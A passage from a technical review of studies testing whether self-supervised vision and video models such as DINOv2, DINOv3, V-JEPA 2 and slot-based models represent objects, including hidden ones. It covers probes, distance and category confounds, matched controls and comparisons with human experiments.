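Here d is the distance between the two patches, measured in patches. The floor c is the probability when they are very far apart. The term a is the extra probability due to closeness at a distance of zero, where P would be a + c. This extra probability shrinks to 37% of its starting value over a distance of λ, and to 14% over 2λ.

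On COCO, a second collection of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. Singal doesn't report a, but P was 0.69 for the nearest pairs. If these were about 2 patches apart on average, a is about 0.37. For two patches 5.5 apart, the formula then gives

P = 0.37 × exp(−1) + 0.43 ≈ 0.57

At a distance of 16 it gives 0.45, close to the 0.44 that Singal measured for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

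Distance also explains most of the effect of object size on the probe's accuracy. The probe got 97.5% of same-object pairs right on the smallest objects, which covered 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. Large objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal compared objects of different sizes at the same distance and found that size made little difference. For pairs less than 3 patches apart in DINOv3, P was 0.74 at every size measured. For pairs 10 to 15 patches apart, it was 0.59 on objects of 8 to 16 patches and 0.54 on the largest objects.

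A probe could show this decline even if the model represented objects. In the training pairs, as in the invented 1,000 pairs at the beginning, closeness predicts the label, so training encourages the probe to use any information about position. Singal found the decline with three types of probe and concluded that it is a property of the representation. But all three were trained on pairs that weren't matched for distance, so all three could have learned to rely on position. The size of the decline did vary, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3. Training a probe on pairs matched for distance would help to show whether the decline comes from the representation or from the probe's training.

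The floor is hard to interpret too, because the formula covers only same-object pairs. If the probe also gave a probability of 0.43 to distant patches on *different* objects, it couldn't distinguish the two cases at that distance.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, give another estimate of how much position contributes. They trained quadratic probes on images of two identical coloured blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that colour, texture and category couldn't help. The best layers of seven models scored between 90.4% and 99.0%, where guessing would score about 50%. They then rotated the patches, or shuffled them within each blob, which broke the outlines but left the blobs in place. Without retraining, the probes still scored 81.3% to 87.3%, presumably in large part because of position. An unbroken outline added 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for thin curves, although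 some of that gain may be because the scrambled images look strange.

### Matching pairs

Distance, size and category are linked in photographs. Chairs often stand next to other chairs, so two objects of the same category may tend to be close together. If a probe mistakes two chairs for one object, either their closeness or their category could be the cause. Singal separated such effects by matching. As an invented example, suppose we have 800 pairs of patches from different objects and count how often a probe correctly predicts "different".

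| | Same category | Different categories | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 210 of 300 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 |
| Distant pairs | 85 of 100 (85%) | 285 of 300 (95%) | 10 |
| All pairs | 295 of 400 (73.75%) | 365 of 400 (91.25%) | 17.5 |

Without matching on distance, same-category pairs seem to score 17.5 points lower than different-category pairs. To match, we sort the pairs into groups with similar distances and compare same-category with different-category pairs within each group. We then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more pairs. Both gaps are 10 points in this example, so the average is also 10. The other 7.5 points arose because same-category pairs were more often close together.

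Before matching on size, Singal's probe did 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones. After matching, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Singal attributes the original gap to the hidden objects in ADE20K, which tend to be larger and more central. This is puzzling, because the probe did worse on large objects when tested on same-object pairs. Perhaps the occlusion comparison used a score that also counted pairs from different objects. There is no sign that partial occlusion does much harm once size is equal, which is what we would expect if the model represented objects, since a mug half hidden by a laptop is still one mug.

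Matching removes only the factors that researchers thought to match. Two chairs around a table share a category, but they usually also share a colour, a material and a style. Matching on distance and size does not control for any of these.

### Two objects of one category

The effect of category remained after matching on distance or size. The probe was less likely to predict "different" when two patches came from different objects of the same category than when they came from objects of different categories. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. It was 12.6 after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points after matching on size, and 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches. *CoViT* (2026), which describes a training method meant to separate different objects of the same category, also reports that vision transformers often confuse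 them.

Singal checked whether the objects' similar features could explain the gap by repeating the test with a plain similarity measure, which predicts "same" when two patches have similar enough activations. The gap with this measure was only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the trained probe detects something related to category beyond plain similarity.

But plain similarity may be an unusually poor measure in these two models. According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), one component of the activations accounts for most of the variation between patches in DINOv2 and DINOv3 and dominates measures of similarity. Scaling this component down raised the small DINOv2's score for outlining objects in one set of videos from 23.7% to 69.6%. A trained probe can learn to ignore the component, so some of the difference between 5 points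 and 13 may reflect a weak baseline. Repeating the comparison with a corrected similarity measure would show how much.

The gap also depends on the layer. The figures of 12 to 13 points come from the layer with the largest gap among the four tested in each model. In DINOv2, the gap was 13.5 points about halfway through the network, 6.8 points about three quarters of the way through, near the layer where Li and colleagues reported their best accuracy, and 4.0 points in the final layer. This doesn't fit well with the red-car test, in which grouping by category was strongest near the end. Some of the disagreement may arise because the red cars were nearly or exactly identical, whereas objects of one category in ordinary photographs usually look different.

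A gap of 13 points is evidence that category influences the probe, but not that the probe uses only category. A probe that used only category would predict "same" for nearly every pair from two chairs, so its gap would be far larger.

### Matching distance and category together

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a probe on pairs of points in photographs. One point was on an object in the centre, and the other was on either the same object or one that overlapped it, with distances matched between the two cases. On 1,020 new pairs, half of them from the same object, closeness alone would give about 50%, but the probe scored 91.9% with the base version of DINOv3 and 89.0% with that of DINOv2. However, the two objects didn't have to share a category, so the probe could often succeed by using category instead, for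 example when one point was on a dog and the other on a sofa.

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, controlled for both closeness and category. They compared, for example, two patches on one zebra with patches on two different zebras in the same photograph. They matched each same-zebra pair to a different-zebra pair with exactly the same distance and direction between the patches. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. On photographs with several objects of one category, closeness alone reached 0.79 before matching and fell to chance afterward.

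Sabri and colleagues examined the models' own attention instead of training a probe. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which calculate how much every patch should draw on every other patch. The researchers used about 100 labelled photographs to choose the best head in each of eight models, then tested these heads on other photographs. Plain similarity between activations reached only 0.55 to 0.63, which supports Singal's view that little is left once closeness and category are removed. The best measures from the attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81, with DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE near the top.

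In these heads, patches on one object tend to draw on the same region of the image. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of that region the patch's address. In DINOv2, comparing addresses gave an AUC of 0.870. To check whether this was just nearby patches drawing on nearby regions, they calculated addresses from artificial attention that depended only on distance, and the AUC fell to 0.518. It was 0.523 when they used the attention from another photograph.

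They also pasted two identical zebras into a scene, and the patches on each copy had their own address. When one copy moved, its address shifted by 4.7 patches on average, while the other's shifted by 1.0. This happened at layer 10 of 12, so a late layer can distinguish identical objects, even though the probe of Li and colleagues confused identical cars in the late layers of a larger DINOv2. The results may differ because Li and colleagues trained their probe on patch activations, while the zebra study examined selected attention heads.

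"Closeness plus category" is therefore too simple a description of what these models contain, but it may still fairly describe much of what the trained same-object probe reads. The most direct way to find out would be to test that probe on Sabri and colleagues' matched pairs, which they didn't do.

Their results also cast doubt on the conclusion that MAE barely groups objects. Li and colleagues argued from MAE's score of 76.3% that grouping depends on the type of training, and Singal found an AUC of 0.54 for MAE with one probe at one layer. But attention in MAE reached 0.81 on the matched pairs, the highest of the eight models. MAE also had the best score in Tartaglini and Lepori's blob experiment, 99.0%, and reached 80.7% in the test by Adeli and colleagues. These studies mostly used a smaller MAE and different images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the low scores seem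 to show that some probes can't easily read the grouping information, not that MAE lacks it.

### Do people depend on distance too?

If human judgements about objects also get worse with distance, a decline in the probe's performance is no reason to deny that the model represents objects. Adeli and colleagues tested 72 students on the same pairs of points. Each student looked at the central point and pressed a button to indicate whether the second point was on the same object. The second point was about 3 degrees of visual angle away in the close condition and 6 degrees in the far one.

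People took longer to respond when two points on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the points were on different objects. People were also slower if the points were on parts with different textures, or if the picture contained several objects of the same category. Same-object probes have trouble under much the same conditions.

Distance slowed people down but hardly affected their accuracy. They were right on 92% of close same-object pairs and 90% of distant ones. A standard measure of how well they could tell "same" from "different", whatever their preference for one answer, was 2.79 for close pairs and 2.84 for distant ones. The probe's probability, by contrast, fell from 0.69 to 0.44 on COCO. The human results support the claim that a system can represent objects and still find distant pairs harder, but they don't show that people make the same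 errors as the probe.

One could reply that a transformer cannot take longer on harder cases. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) proposes that human attention spreads through an object from one patch to similar ones, so it would take longer to reach a distant point but would usually get there. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a difficulty that slows people down might make the model less accurate. Experimenters could test this plausible explanation by showing people the pictures very briefly. If people's accuracy then fell with distance, their results would look more like the probe's.

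The human experiment also covered a limited range of distances. The distant point was only about a fifth of the screen's width from the centre, while some of Singal's pairs were more than 22 patches apart. People may do worse at such distances, though it is hard to believe they would often fail to see that both ends of a bus are part of the same bus.

### Is a handle part of the mug?

ADE20K also labels the parts of some objects, so Singal could pair a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the whole object. The probe predicted "same" as often for these pairs as for two patches within the whole object, and far more often than for patches on unrelated objects.

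This result favours objects over parts if "object" has Spelke's sense, in which a mug is one object because its handle moves with it. A probe that detected only whether two patches belonged to the same part would have separated the handle from the rest of the mug. But the result doesn't favour objects over closeness or category. The handle is next to the rest of the mug, and both patches belong to something in the category "mug", so a probe that used only these clues would also predict "same". Singal doesn't report matching these pairs on distance.

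Alternatively, the model may be unable to tell the handle from the mug's body. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) found that when a patch lies across the boundary between two parts, its activations mix the features of both. A thin handle may have few patches to itself. If the model can't separate the two parts, a probe will predict "same" even if the model doesn't represent that they belong together. An experimenter could check by training a second probe on the same activations to recognise parts. If it can distinguish handle from body while the same-object probe groups them, the model has information about both the parts and their grouping.

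Sabri and colleagues ran a stricter test with people in photographs. They compared two body parts of one person, such as the head and torso, with the same two parts split between two people. Both pairs of patches had the same distance and direction between them. Addresses in DINOv2 distinguished the cases with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for plain similarity between activations. Closeness, category and type of part can't explain this result, so it is much better evidence that the model represents whole objects than the handle and mug example.

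Even so, there isn't always one correct way to group parts. A wheel is part of a car, but a wheel leaning against a garage wall is an object in its own right. Huang and colleagues accept that what counts as a feature and what counts as an object depends on the level of description. *Modern GLOM* (2026) goes further and presents a model that labels each pixel at five levels, so that one region can be a part at one level and a whole at another. The labels for a same-object probe determine which level it tests. If they come from outlines of whole objects, a model that represented parts and wholes equally well would still appear to group every part with its whole.

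### What causes the decline

Singal's account rests on few measurements. The comparison across depth covers four layers in each of two models, and the results for parts and occlusion come only from ADE20K and the DINO family. The fitted value of λ changes with the type of probe and how the distances are grouped, so 5.5 patches is a rough estimate.

The formula also uses straight-line distance, which for some shapes differs greatly from distance along the object. Two patches on neighbouring loops of a coiled hose are close together in the image but far apart along the hose. If a model groups patches by following an object from one patch to the next, distance along the object should matter more than straight-line distance. Long, curved objects would be good for comparing the two.

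No one has established why the decline occurs. Singal lists several possible causes, including attention's bias towards nearby patches, the way the model encodes position, and the typical shapes of the outlines in the training data. The probe's own training probably belongs on the list too. Singal suggests disturbing the model's information about position to see whether the decline changes.

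## Ruling out motion and events with hidden objects

Researchers can use video to test whether a model tracks a mug over time, but video also gives the probe new cues. A probe might predict "same object" from shared motion alone, or detect only an event, such as a roll or a spill. Researchers can remove the visible motion by hiding the object, then check whether the model still carries information about it.

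### What continues when the motion stops

Suppose a ball lies on the floor, rolls behind a box, comes out on the other side and stops. The table shows when four possible signals in a network would be active.

| What the signal represents | Ball at rest | Rolling in view | Rolling behind the box | At rest again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible appearance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible motion | No | Yes | No | No |
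| The roll, an event | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ball still exists after it stops rolling, but the roll is over. Hiding the ball behind a box isn't enough alone to tell whether a network represents the ball or the roll, because the roll also continues out of sight. The network might predict that something will come out on the right because something went in on the left, without any information about what is behind the box while it is hidden.

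A lingering copy of the last view would also be active in all four columns. But it would show the ball where it disappeared, which is the wrong place if the ball keeps moving or someone carries it away in a container.

### Surprise at impossible videos

Intuitive-physics benchmarks adapt the violation-of-expectation method from infant research. Each item pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known positive result, from tests of V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Its encoder turns video into activations, and its predictor estimates the activations for parts that the encoder did not receive.

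To measure surprise, the researchers give the model a few frames and compare its prediction with what follows:

S = ‖ẑ − z‖₁

Here ẑ is the predicted activations for the next frames, z is the activations the encoder computes from those frames, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The model gets a pair right if S is higher on average for the impossible video. This test requires no probe and no training on the benchmark.

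V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated videos in which objects vanish, change shape or jump. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. To check whether a network could pick the right video without training, Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 untrained networks. On object permanence in IntPhys, these averaged 51.4%, compared with 85.7% for five trained models of a smaller size. The gap was narrower on GRASP (54.1% against 70.7%) and InfLevel (52.5% against 72.1%).

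Training on ordinary video had clearly taught V-JEPA something about how scenes continue, but the evidence that it represents objects is weaker. On solidity and collisions, the trained models did not do significantly better than the untrained ones. Both V-JEPA and people also did worse when the violation happened behind a screen, which is the condition that matters most for object permanence.

### What else can raise the error

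Impossible events raise V-JEPA's prediction error only slightly. In the IntPhys videos on object permanence, the error averaged about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, with a mean difference of 0.008 within a pair. The error varied more than this among videos of the same kind, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, so anything that makes one video slightly harder to predict could outweigh the violation. For example, Garrido and colleagues note that the error jumps when an object enters the scene, although nothing impossible has happened. On IntPhys they can filter out such jumps by taking the lowest error over several lengths of preceding video.

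Matching the two videos in a pair helps, but they must still differ after the violation, often in motion. The possible video has more motion if the violation is a ball failing to come out from behind a screen, while the impossible video has more if a ball appears from nowhere. A model whose error rose with the amount of motion would get the first pair wrong and the second right. A model that reacted to any abrupt change in motion might do better, still without representing objects.

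Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error rises in the right place. They marked the patches where each violation becomes visible and scored V-JEPA models separately on the whole video and on those patches. For a model at an early stage of training on footage from young children's head cameras, the two methods gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). This model was near chance overall, so some of the difference may be noise. The evidence is clearer for a model trained on a similar collection. On videos that test whether objects follow a continuous path, it scored about 80% on the whole video but 54% on the marked patches, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A larger model's score instead rose from about 68% on the whole video to 73% on the marked patches.

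In one of Xu and Cai's examples, three of the four models had a higher error at the marked patches for the *possible* video. Xu and Cai suggest that movement found only in the possible video may be the cause, but they haven't tested this.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests V-JEPA 2, the model's successor, on real footage of magic tricks. It reports that V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of movement, not the moments that viewers had rated as surprising. This provides little evidence about hidden objects in particular, because in one collection only 3 of 99 rated moments fell within a second of a closed hand visibly opening again.

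### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar therefore examined V-JEPA 2's predictions for the hidden place itself. They rendered pairs of videos of a ball moving in a straight line at constant speed. The two videos in each pair are identical up to a certain frame. The ball then continues in one and vanishes in the other, and the videos differ only inside the strip along which the ball travels.

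From that frame on, the researchers delete the strip's patches from the encoder's input. The remaining input is the same for both versions and shows nothing impossible, so a reaction to strange motion can't decide the result. The predictor fills in the missing activations, ẑ. The encoder then processes each complete video to give two references, z_present and z_absent. The researchers classify a scene as "present" if ẑ is closer to z_present than to z_absent. Any information in ẑ about the ball must come from the frames before the ball disappeared.

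Xie and Alanwar also calculate a signed distance:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Suppose the references are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 31 units from "absent" and 30 from "present". Then e = (31 − 30)/10 = 0.1, and the verdict is "present". A value of 1 would mean a perfect match with the world that contains the ball, and 0 would mean the prediction is equally far from both references.

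The test used 60 scenes, with four sizes of ball, up to four moving distractors and five random variations of each combination. Each patch covers two frames, so the test gives one result per scene at each 0.27-second step. For the Huge version of V-JEPA 2, the share of "present" results fell from 0.92 just after the ball disappeared to 0.00 at the next step. It fell from 0.58 to 0.00 for the Large version and from 0.98 to 0.17 for the Giant version.

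This collapse looks smaller in the signed distance, which moved only from +0.014 to −0.030. The prediction was close to the midpoint both times, and a small shift reversed nearly all the verdicts.

### The controls

The table gives the main controls and variations. Unless it says otherwise, the results are shares of "present" verdicts for the Huge version.

| Change to the test | Explanation it checks | Result |
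|---|---|---|
| The ball is never drawn | The predictor favours "present" anyway | 0.30 at first, then at most 0.02 |
| The strip is hidden in every frame | The same bias, with no view of the strip | 0.12 at first, then 0.00 (Large version) |
| The ball leaves the picture just as the strip disappears | Having seen any ball is enough | 0.30 at first, then at most 0.02 |
| The ball stops before it disappears | The predictor only fails to continue the motion | 0.83 at 0.27 seconds, then 0.41 on average |
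| A third reference shows the ball stopped | "Absent" conceals a ball left where it was last seen | "Gone" is nearest in 60% to 97% of verdicts from 0.8 seconds |
| A copy of the last visible activations replaces the prediction | Simple freezing does as well | 1.00 at 0.27 seconds and 0.58 at 1.07 |
| The strip reappears for the last four frames, with the ball in it | The predictor needs evidence from both sides | Only the neighbouring step rises, from 0.00 to 0.15 |
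| The frame rate is two or four times higher | The limit is a number of steps, not a time | 0.50 at 0.27 seconds at both rates, then at most 0.25 |

The ball's size made little difference. A copy of the predictor's last view is a demanding comparison when the ball is stationary, because an unchanged picture is then correct. The copy gave "present" in 97% to 98% of scenes on average, so the predictor did worse than the copy.

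Another control exposed a fault in the measurement. For VideoMAE, a model that fills in missing pixels instead of activations, the share of "present" verdicts for a large plain ball was between 0.73 and 1.00 even when the ball's strip had been hidden from the start. VideoMAE had seemed to keep track of the ball because its bland guesses happened to match a ball with no texture. A chequered ball removed this false match, and the largest version of VideoMAE then kept track of only the biggest ball, for about 0.3 seconds.

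Hiding a strip partway through a video also differs from V-JEPA 2's training, which hides blocks covering about 90% of the picture for the whole clip. So Xie and Alanwar hid a block in every frame and kept the ball in view for 2.1 seconds as it approached the block. The Huge version now gave 0.52 at the second step and 0.30 at the third. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, its first five values were 1.00, 0.87, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.90, and the sixth was 0.27. The ball therefore lasted 1.1 seconds, the longest result for any released version. The control without a ball gave 0.70 at the first step and almost nothing afterwards. The Large and Giant versions still lost the ball by the second step.

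This may be because the predictor fills a gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant whenever it can, and uses information from earlier only when those patches are missing. Xie and Alanwar treat this as a hypothesis. Whether or not it is right, the 0.27 seconds applies to only one way of hiding the ball, so it does not show that the Huge version is unable to retain information about the ball for longer.

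### The encoder and the predictor

A linear probe on the encoder's activations detected whether the ball was there with 100% accuracy, even at a radius of 4 pixels. But this was for patches where the ball was in view, so it tests perception and not memory.

Better evidence about memory comes from scenes in which an opaque box closes over the ball and moves on. A probe could tell from the box's patches whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. This evidence is still limited because the encoder processes a whole clip at once, so the patches on the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames in which the ball was visible. The information might be lost once those frames were no longer in the clip.

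The predictor did far worse with the same kind of scene. The verdict was "present" in 5% of scenes when a moving box opened after 0.53 seconds, and in none when it opened after 2 seconds. To check that the gap didn't come from using a trained probe on the encoder and a distance on the predictor, Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and in none later. Someone who probed only the encoder could conclude that V-JEPA 2 represents hidden objects, and someone who tested only the predictor could conclude that it doesn't, so the claim has to name the part of the model as well as the layer.

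The encoder also fails with real hands. Xie and Alanwar took footage of a hand closing and pasted a coin onto the palm while it was still open. A probe detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56% to 59% accuracy once the hand had closed.

They then trained the predictor on such clips, using hands that closed over a coin and hands that never held one. It learned to predict a coin when the hand reopened, but it also predicted one in every clip where someone showed the coin and took it away before the hand closed. It had apparently learned only to associate a hand having held a coin with the hand later revealing one. Adding these clips to the training and also adjusting the encoder removed the error. On unseen clips from one dataset, the model then predicted the coin every time it was in the hand and never otherwise, though there were only eight such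 events, and only three of them had a version with the coin taken away.

### How one control reverses a verdict

Cosmos-Predict1-4B instead converts video into a sequence of discrete codes, or tokens, and predicts each one from those before it. This leaves no gap to fill in, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations when a box opens, one with a ball inside and one without.

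They give the difference in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm of a probability. If one outcome is 1 nat more probable than another, it is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable, and 2 nats make it about 7.4 times as probable. A raw difference would be misleading, because tokens that show a ball are harder to predict than tokens that show an empty box. Xie and Alanwar therefore subtract the same difference for a control scene:

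memory = [log P(ball) − log P(no ball)] in the test scene − [log P(ball) − log P(no ball)] in the control scene

One control is a box that never held a ball. In the other, a ball leaves the picture just as the box closes.

| Box | Time hidden | Against a box that never held a ball | Against a ball that left the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 nats | −2.7 nats |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |
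| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |

With only the first control, Cosmos seems to remember a ball carried in a moving box. A memory of +20.1 nats means the odds of a ball are about 540 million times higher than in the control scene. The number is large because it adds up small preferences over all the tokens in the box's region. With roughly 30 tokens, each would contribute a factor of about two.

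The second control removes the effect, because a ball that merely left the picture also raised the evidence for a ball in the box, by 20.1 − (−2.7) = 22.8 nats (the difference between the two columns). Showing Cosmos a ball anywhere was enough to make it predict one when the box opened. The remaining effect of −2.7 nats could easily be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −9.0 to +3.0. The −10.3 nats at the longer delay is reliably negative, and Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for it.

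When the box is stationary, about half of the effect remains with the second control, so Cosmos does carry information about where a ball disappeared. But it doesn't seem to link the ball to the box that moves it.

### Training on objects that never persist

If a benchmark measures permanence, a model shouldn't improve on it by training on scenes in which no object persists. Xie and Alanwar tested this by training only the predictor of the Huge version of V-JEPA 2, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes. The ball, the box and the distractors jumped to random positions in every frame, so no object could be followed from one frame to the next, although the background stayed the same.

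Training on scenes without persistent objects still raised accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 88.7%, averaged over three training runs. Scenes in which nothing moved raised it to 93.8%, and scenes with ordinary motion to 94.3%. So about half the improvement came without any persistent objects, perhaps because the model became familiar with rendered images. The motionless scenes lost their advantage over the scenes without persistence (90.6% and 91.0%) when Xie and Alanwar scored the models by their lowest error over several lengths of preceding video. Their version of this rule gave the released model only 70.0%, well below published results for V-JEPA models, so scores under it are useful only for comparing their own models.

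The hidden-object test has a similar problem. After training on jumping objects, the predictor gave "present" for a hidden stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes, and for a moving one in 95% of scenes at 0.53 seconds. Either the predictor had learned to copy what it last received, or the released model had failed partly because it was unfamiliar with this kind of picture, which would also weaken the main finding. All the ball scenes came from one program, and nobody has run the two-world comparison on real footage of objects passing behind things.

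### Verdict or trace

Although the verdict soon changes to "absent", something of the ball remains in the prediction. To measure how much, Xie and Alanwar draw a line from the "absent" reference to the "present" one and calculate how far along it the prediction lies:

α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. α is 0 at "absent" and 1 at "present". For a moving ball hidden for 0.53 seconds, α was 0.43. It was 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. The prediction kept (0.43 − 0.14)/(0.87 − 0.14), or about 40%, of what the copy kept. For a ball in a moving box, this percentage fell from 41% after 0.53 seconds to 14% after 2.93 seconds.

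This trace is specific to the place where the ball should be. When the ball had left the picture instead of being hidden, α was between 0.15 and 0.19, barely higher than with no ball. A new probe trained on the predictor's output also separated scenes with a hidden ball from either control almost perfectly.

Xie and Alanwar emphasise the verdict because it is what a system relying on the prediction would get. But a verdict can hide a fairly strong expectation. V-JEPA 2's training penalises absolute differences, and the best guess under that penalty is the median, not the average. If the target were a single number, 1 when the ball is there and 0 when it isn't, a predictor that gave the ball a 40% chance of being there should output 0, the same as one with no memory. Real activations are more complicated, so an α of 0.43 doesn't mean a 43% chance either. Testing a predictor whose correct probabilities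 are known would show how the two measures relate to the probability it assigns.

The trace shows that the prediction contains information about the hidden ball. But permanence in the usual sense means that the model treats the ball as still there, and a trace that only a specially trained probe can find is not enough to show that. A high share of "present" verdicts can also mislead. After training on scenes with containers, the predictor gave "present" for a ball in a closed box in every scene. But in the test with the strip, it mostly kept giving "present" for 1.6 seconds even when the last frames showed that the ball was gone. A good result would be a "present" verdict along with a prediction that moves when the container moves and changes when the ball is taken out.

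### Models with built-in slots

Some models represent a video as a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for the patches in each frame. Ideally, each slot takes the patches of one object and follows that object from frame to frame.

A model that represents objects with slots may still lose information about an object when it is hidden. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual method updates every slot fully in every frame. When an object is hidden, its slot takes in whatever is now visible at the old location, which overwrites the information about the object. *TSA* (2026) describes the same problem and adds a learned activation score between 0 and 1 for each slot. A slot with a score near 1 follows the current frame, while a slot with a score near 0 keeps its previous state.

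The iSEE model separates what an object looks like from where it is. When a slot receives much less attention from the picture than before, the model holds the appearance fixed, while a component called the walker keeps updating the position by following whatever now covers the object. It learns only from where objects reappear, without labels. In rendered videos with a still camera, objects returned to their own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast, the slot model iSEE builds on.

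The table shows how well each method located hidden targets. The score is the percentage of frames with a hidden target in which the predicted box sufficiently overlapped the true one.

| Method | Behind something | Under a still cone | Carried by a cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| iSEE with the position frozen | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| iSEE | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| RAM, trained with labels | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 |

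The carried objects are the best evidence, because a frozen copy of the last position does badly on them. Paudel and colleagues also added their changes one at a time. This showed that keeping an object's identity and knowing its location are separate abilities. Holding the slots fixed during occlusion raised the rate of return in SlotContrast from 32% to 78%, but it raised the score for hidden positions only from 6.6 to 19.6. In the full model, the walker raised that score from 30.1 to 80.9.

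Because the walker follows the cone, it would presumably keep following it even if the target had slipped out unseen. A control like the ball that leaves the picture would show whether the model's prediction depends on the target or only on the cone. Scores were also much lower with a moving camera, at 46.3 for carried objects, and on real driving videos cars returned to their slot after only 48% of occlusions. Slots sometimes switched to a similar-looking object, as in the problem of the two identical mugs.

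### When the object stays but the event stops

Video generators can be used to check objects and events separately. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) prompted nine of them to start a process, such as water filling a glass, and then hide it with a screen, darkness or a turn of the camera. An AI judge assessed whether the process had advanced when it came back into view, whether it was physically plausible, and whether the objects were still the same. Every model passed all three checks in fewer than 10% of cases. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro together, the process advanced in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view and in 17.4% when it was hidden.

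Some models kept the objects but did not continue the event. HY-WorldPlay, which lets the user steer the camera, passed the object check in 88.2% of videos, yet the hidden process never advanced. These results don't show that the model represents objects but not events, because a model that restored the earlier picture would get the same scores, since nothing in a still picture vanishes, changes or jumps. As with V-JEPA 2, the test needs an object that should have moved while it was hidden.

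Moving objects are harder to score. *World Observer* (2026) argues that AI judges in benchmarks like this one rate whether a reappearance looks natural, and can't verify where the object went while it was hidden. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used human raters and animations with a known correct continuation. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, so a model that only remembers which object was on the left will get it wrong.

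Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator on 1.5 million such animations. In blind comparisons of 14 models, it came third with a rating of 1,679.5, behind two models tied at 1,723.6. On this scale, that gap means raters would prefer either leader to it about 56% of the time. The ratings rank the models but don't show how often any of them kept track of the hidden object. The exam's examples were new but came from the same 150 animation programs as the training examples, so the exam doesn't test whether the ability carries over to other scenes.

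### Separating event codes from object codes

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a video model's activations represent hidden objects or only the events they take part in. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. A ball's direction of motion became readable at the same depth.

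The two probes used largely different parts of the activations, which suggests they were not reading the same thing. The angle between the sets of activation directions they relied on averaged 69 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. Interfering with attention to nearby patches and frames also affected the probes differently. One version of this interference reduced accuracy on impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%, about chance, but left most of the information about the direction of motion. Another removed nearly all the information about the direction of motion but left accuracy on impossible videos at 61.7%.

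So the probe for impossible videos isn't simply reading direction of motion, but it could still be reading an event. Shuffled frames became detectable at the same depth, which suggests that these layers register breaks in continuity of any kind. A signal for "something changed abruptly" would separate many impossible videos from possible ones without representing what changed. The angle can't show whether the model represents objects or only events, because a model that represented objects would also represent "the ball vanished" separately from "the ball is moving left".

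The depth at which accuracy peaks may also depend on the benchmark. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score on one set of closely matched videos rose from 51.6% a quarter of the way through the model to 86.3% at the final layer, whereas Joseph and colleagues found accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

A direct test could use two identical balls that differ only in where they started. In some clips the balls roll behind a screen, and in others a hand lifts them over and lowers them behind it. The final positions are balanced so that the probe can't use them to identify the balls. An experimenter would train the probe on only the rolling clips to tell the hidden balls apart, then test it on the lifting clips and on frames where the balls have stopped. The probe should still work if the model represents the individual balls, but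 its accuracy should fall to about 50% if the model represents only the rolling motion.

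## Showing that the model uses the information

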